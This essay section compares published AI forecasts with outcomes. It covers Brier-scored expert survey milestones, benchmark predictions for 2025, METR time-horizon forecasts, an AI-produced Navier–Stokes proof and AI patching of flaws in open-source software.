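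## How the forecasts have fared

To score a forecast, someone must first decide whether the event happened. They can judge the evidence themselves, look up the score on a benchmark that the forecast named in advance, or wait for a public event such as a mathematical proof. People have now tried all three methods on forecasts about AI.

### One person's verdicts on the 2016 survey

In its first expert survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks, and it repeated the questions almost word for word in 2023. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, looked for public evidence that AI had done each task by February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. Because the survey's definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to build the system, Levermore compared the results with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

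The experts' answers implied that AI would have reached about 9 of the 32 milestones. Levermore judged that it had reached 10, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. A total can be right by accident, though, if the experts expected the wrong milestones. The Brier score checks each forecast separately:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability given to milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

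The experts scored 0.21. Levermore's list of forecasts and verdicts shows where that number comes from. Each forecast is rounded to one of the three probabilities that the survey asked about:

| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Judged met | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The penalties add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. Most of the total comes from six milestones that AI reached despite rounded forecasts of only 10%. The rounding is slightly unfair to the experts, because many of these forecasts were somewhat above 10%.

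Levermore also calculated what the experts would have scored with different dates. Expecting everything 1.5 times later would have scored 0.27, and 1.5 times sooner would have scored 0.29, so the dates were about right overall. It is less clear that the experts knew which milestones would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts' score.

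The score also depends on a few debatable verdicts. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed two of them, deciding that AI could not yet beat the best StarCraft 2 players under the survey's conditions but could explain its own moves in a game. The first change didn't affect the score, because the forecast was 50%. The second raised it from 0.19 to 0.21. Readers also disputed the verdict that AI couldn't write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. A teacher who marked one by ChatGPT gave it 5 out of 9. Counting that milestone as met would raise the score to 0.24, about as much as if the experts had expected all 32 milestones 1.2 times sooner.

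Scoring the forecasts again would be more informative now, because by mid-2026, ten years after the survey, the median forecast date for a 50% chance of being reached had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones.

### Benchmarks named in advance

Forecasters can avoid such disputes by predicting a number that someone else will publish. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an AI Digest survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. The forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

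Epoch AI published the outcomes. The last column below divides the rise that the median forecaster expected by the rise that occurred.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
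| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

These are good forecasts, although an announcement during the survey improved the FrontierMath one. OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 24% on the benchmark, and people who answered afterwards gave higher forecasts.

Naming a benchmark lets the organisers write precise rules before the result is known. For SWE-bench Verified, they accepted only a model's first attempt at each problem. They didn't count OpenAI's reported score of 71.7% for o3 because they understood it to be the best of five tries. For RE-Bench, they required that an agent cost no more than the human experts.

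Even so, settling some of the numbers took judgement. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it. The starting score for Cybench was out of date, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The outdated score may be one reason the forecast was low. Epoch AI suggests two others: some forecasters didn't extrapolate the trend, and some expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

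Whether a forecast came true can depend on the benchmark used to test it. Computer-science students completed 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, and agents had reached that level by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the best agent on ClawBench completed only a third of the benchmark's errands on live websites. A bet that agents would use computers as well as people by 2026 would have won if judged on OSWorld but lost if judged on ClawBench. Similarly, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores both failed Hong's test on real work.

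Predicting benchmarks well doesn't show that a forecaster is right about the longer term. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task only after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. It suggests that the results, taken naively, put AI on track to reach that point in 2030, as the median forecaster expected.

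### Risk levels and revenue

Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its published risk levels during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 40% for persuasion and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The levels for cybersecurity and autonomy rose early in the year. In April, OpenAI replaced its framework, dropped persuasion and changed how it tracked the weapons risks. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they could no longer resolve the weapons question, but the final results count it as a "yes".

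Because there are so few questions, the median forecasts' Brier score depends heavily on whether the weapons question counts. The score is 0.26 with that question and 0.14 without it. If a forecast is tied to a company's own scale, it can be checked only while the company keeps using that scale.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the miss, and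 faster growth than they expected explains the rest.

Forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. It is therefore hard to describe the group as simply too excited or too cautious about AI's effects outside the laboratory.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

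Forecasters often predict METR's time horizon because it has no maximum score. In January 2026, when the longest published 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's median.

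The match is less exact than it looks, because the 27 hours come from a new set of tasks, which Cotra had expected METR to need. The previous change of tasks, in January, raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. If this change shifted results by as much in either direction, today's best public models would have a horizon of between 17 and 42 hours on the old tasks. The forecast still looks good, but it is impossible to tell from these numbers whether it was slightly high or slightly low. Cotra later wrote a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but the January median has held up better than that title might suggest.

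The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did worse with the 80% horizon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest 80% horizon when it opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

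The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older estimate. At the faster rate METR published in January, one doubling every 131 days, 1.5 hours would grow to 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a forecaster who followed only the newer trend would probably have been more accurate.

No 80% horizon has been published to go with the 27-hour figure. If the gap between the two horizons is as wide as it was for GPT-5, the best public models now have an 80% horizon of just under five hours, well above all three medians. The panel's longer forecasts would then look too late as well. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from five hours, it would reach eight hours in early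 2027.

The panel's forecasts in an earlier round missed by more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The gain was smaller than it sounds. As one reader pointed out, the test had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them.

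### The same scenario, early and late

Forecasters who build detailed models have also been surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI assistance now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless companies deliberately slow down.

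That is a large revision to base mainly on one report, given that METR's estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Lifland and colleagues also support the revision with several simpler extrapolations, most of which also point to 2027. But some of these start from the same acceleration or from companies' own figures, so they aren't fully independent checks.

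Lifland and colleagues also compared the 1.7 figure with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a rapid surge in AI's abilities. By this measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario. Eleven days later, Naam compared the same scenario with data on the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the task length in the scenario was 111 times that at OpenAI and 114 times that at Google. Both comparisons can be correct, because AI may speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks. Readers can choose their own measure when a scenario doesn't specify how to check it.

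### A famous mathematics problem

A milestone that is a public event seems to need no separate measure. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when an AI that received a list of famous open questions, such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". The averaged forecast reached a 50% chance in 2050.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

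The milestone came 24 years earlier than forecast, but one early arrival doesn't prove the forecast probability wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply a chance of about 7% within the first three. The 2023 respondents could have been unlucky on this one milestone, though bad luck is a less plausible explanation for several early arrivals.

The proof is correct, but whether it meets the milestone depends on who had the idea. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

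Under the survey's wording, the AI is given only a list of problems. Choosing the problem for the agents departs slightly from this, but letting them use published mathematics doesn't, since any mathematician would use it. It would be a serious departure if someone told the agents which unpublished method to try, because finding the method is much of the work, or steered them away from dead ends during the 88 hours. The proof contains no trace of such help. A complete record of the instructions would show any hints given during the project, though it might not show why OpenAI chose this problem.

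On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can break down without any outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). AI did much of the work, but two mathematicians were involved throughout, so the proof doesn't meet the survey's wording.

Another OpenAI project fits the wording better. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It made progress on fewer than one in ten, but the milestone requires only one solution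 to a long-standing problem, so AI has very probably met it, whatever the truth about Navier–Stokes.

As recently as January, Cotra doubted that AI would write a mathematics or computer-science paper good enough for a top journal or conference by the end of 2026.

### A flaw in widely used software

The survey's security milestone, finding and patching a flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, is a much more ordinary event. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2033.

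Finding such flaws has become routine. The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found. There is also good evidence that AI can patch flaws. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found.

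Very likely, at least one of these repairs, or of the many others that companies make with AI, satisfied the milestone. But a news report isn't enough to confirm a particular case, because the bug may not have been a security flaw, or the project's engineers may have told the agent where to look. It's also unclear how to count the users of a library, which may have few direct users but be part of an application that millions of people run.

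A tester could settle the question with few resources. The agent would get a one-sentence instruction and a list of popular projects. It would have to submit an attack that works on a project's current version and a patch that stops the attack without breaking the project's existing tests. The project's maintainers would then decide whether to accept the patch. The tester should get their agreement beforehand, because volunteers shouldn't have to read hundreds of false alarms to test a forecast.

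### Where the survey's agent milestones stand

All six of the survey's milestones for agents at a computer are dated 2028 or later, and AI has probably reached most of them already. They are not representative of the survey's 39 tasks, which also include wiring a house and folding laundry. Levermore found that progress in writing text and code since 2016 had been faster than the experts expected, while progress in robotics and games had been slower. Respondents had started to adjust their forecasts by 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the even-odds dates for the 32 tasks repeated from the 2022 survey had moved one year earlier on average, although 11 had moved later.

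In the table, "met" means that AI has succeeded at least once, at any price. This is close to the survey's definition of "feasible", but a much lower standard than doing the job reliably.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Strictest test available | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model | 2028 | PostTrainBench | Met by February 2026; the best agent improved scores on all seven benchmarks |
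| Build a payment site | 2028 | Vibe Code Bench, Alipay-PIBench and BaxBench, each for part of the job | Probably met, but no test covers a whole site, including its security |
| Find and patch a security flaw | 2033 | None that follows the wording; Claude's repairs to open-source libraries come closest | Very probably met |
| Replicate a paper | 2035 | PaperBench, without the original code | Probably met for some papers; the share fully replicated is unknown |
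| Run a study and write the paper | 2042 | Peer review at a leading conference | Not shown; the closest case, in 2025, had minor human help |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | 2050 | A computer-checked proof, with a record of human input | Very probably met; the source of the Navier–Stokes method is disputed |
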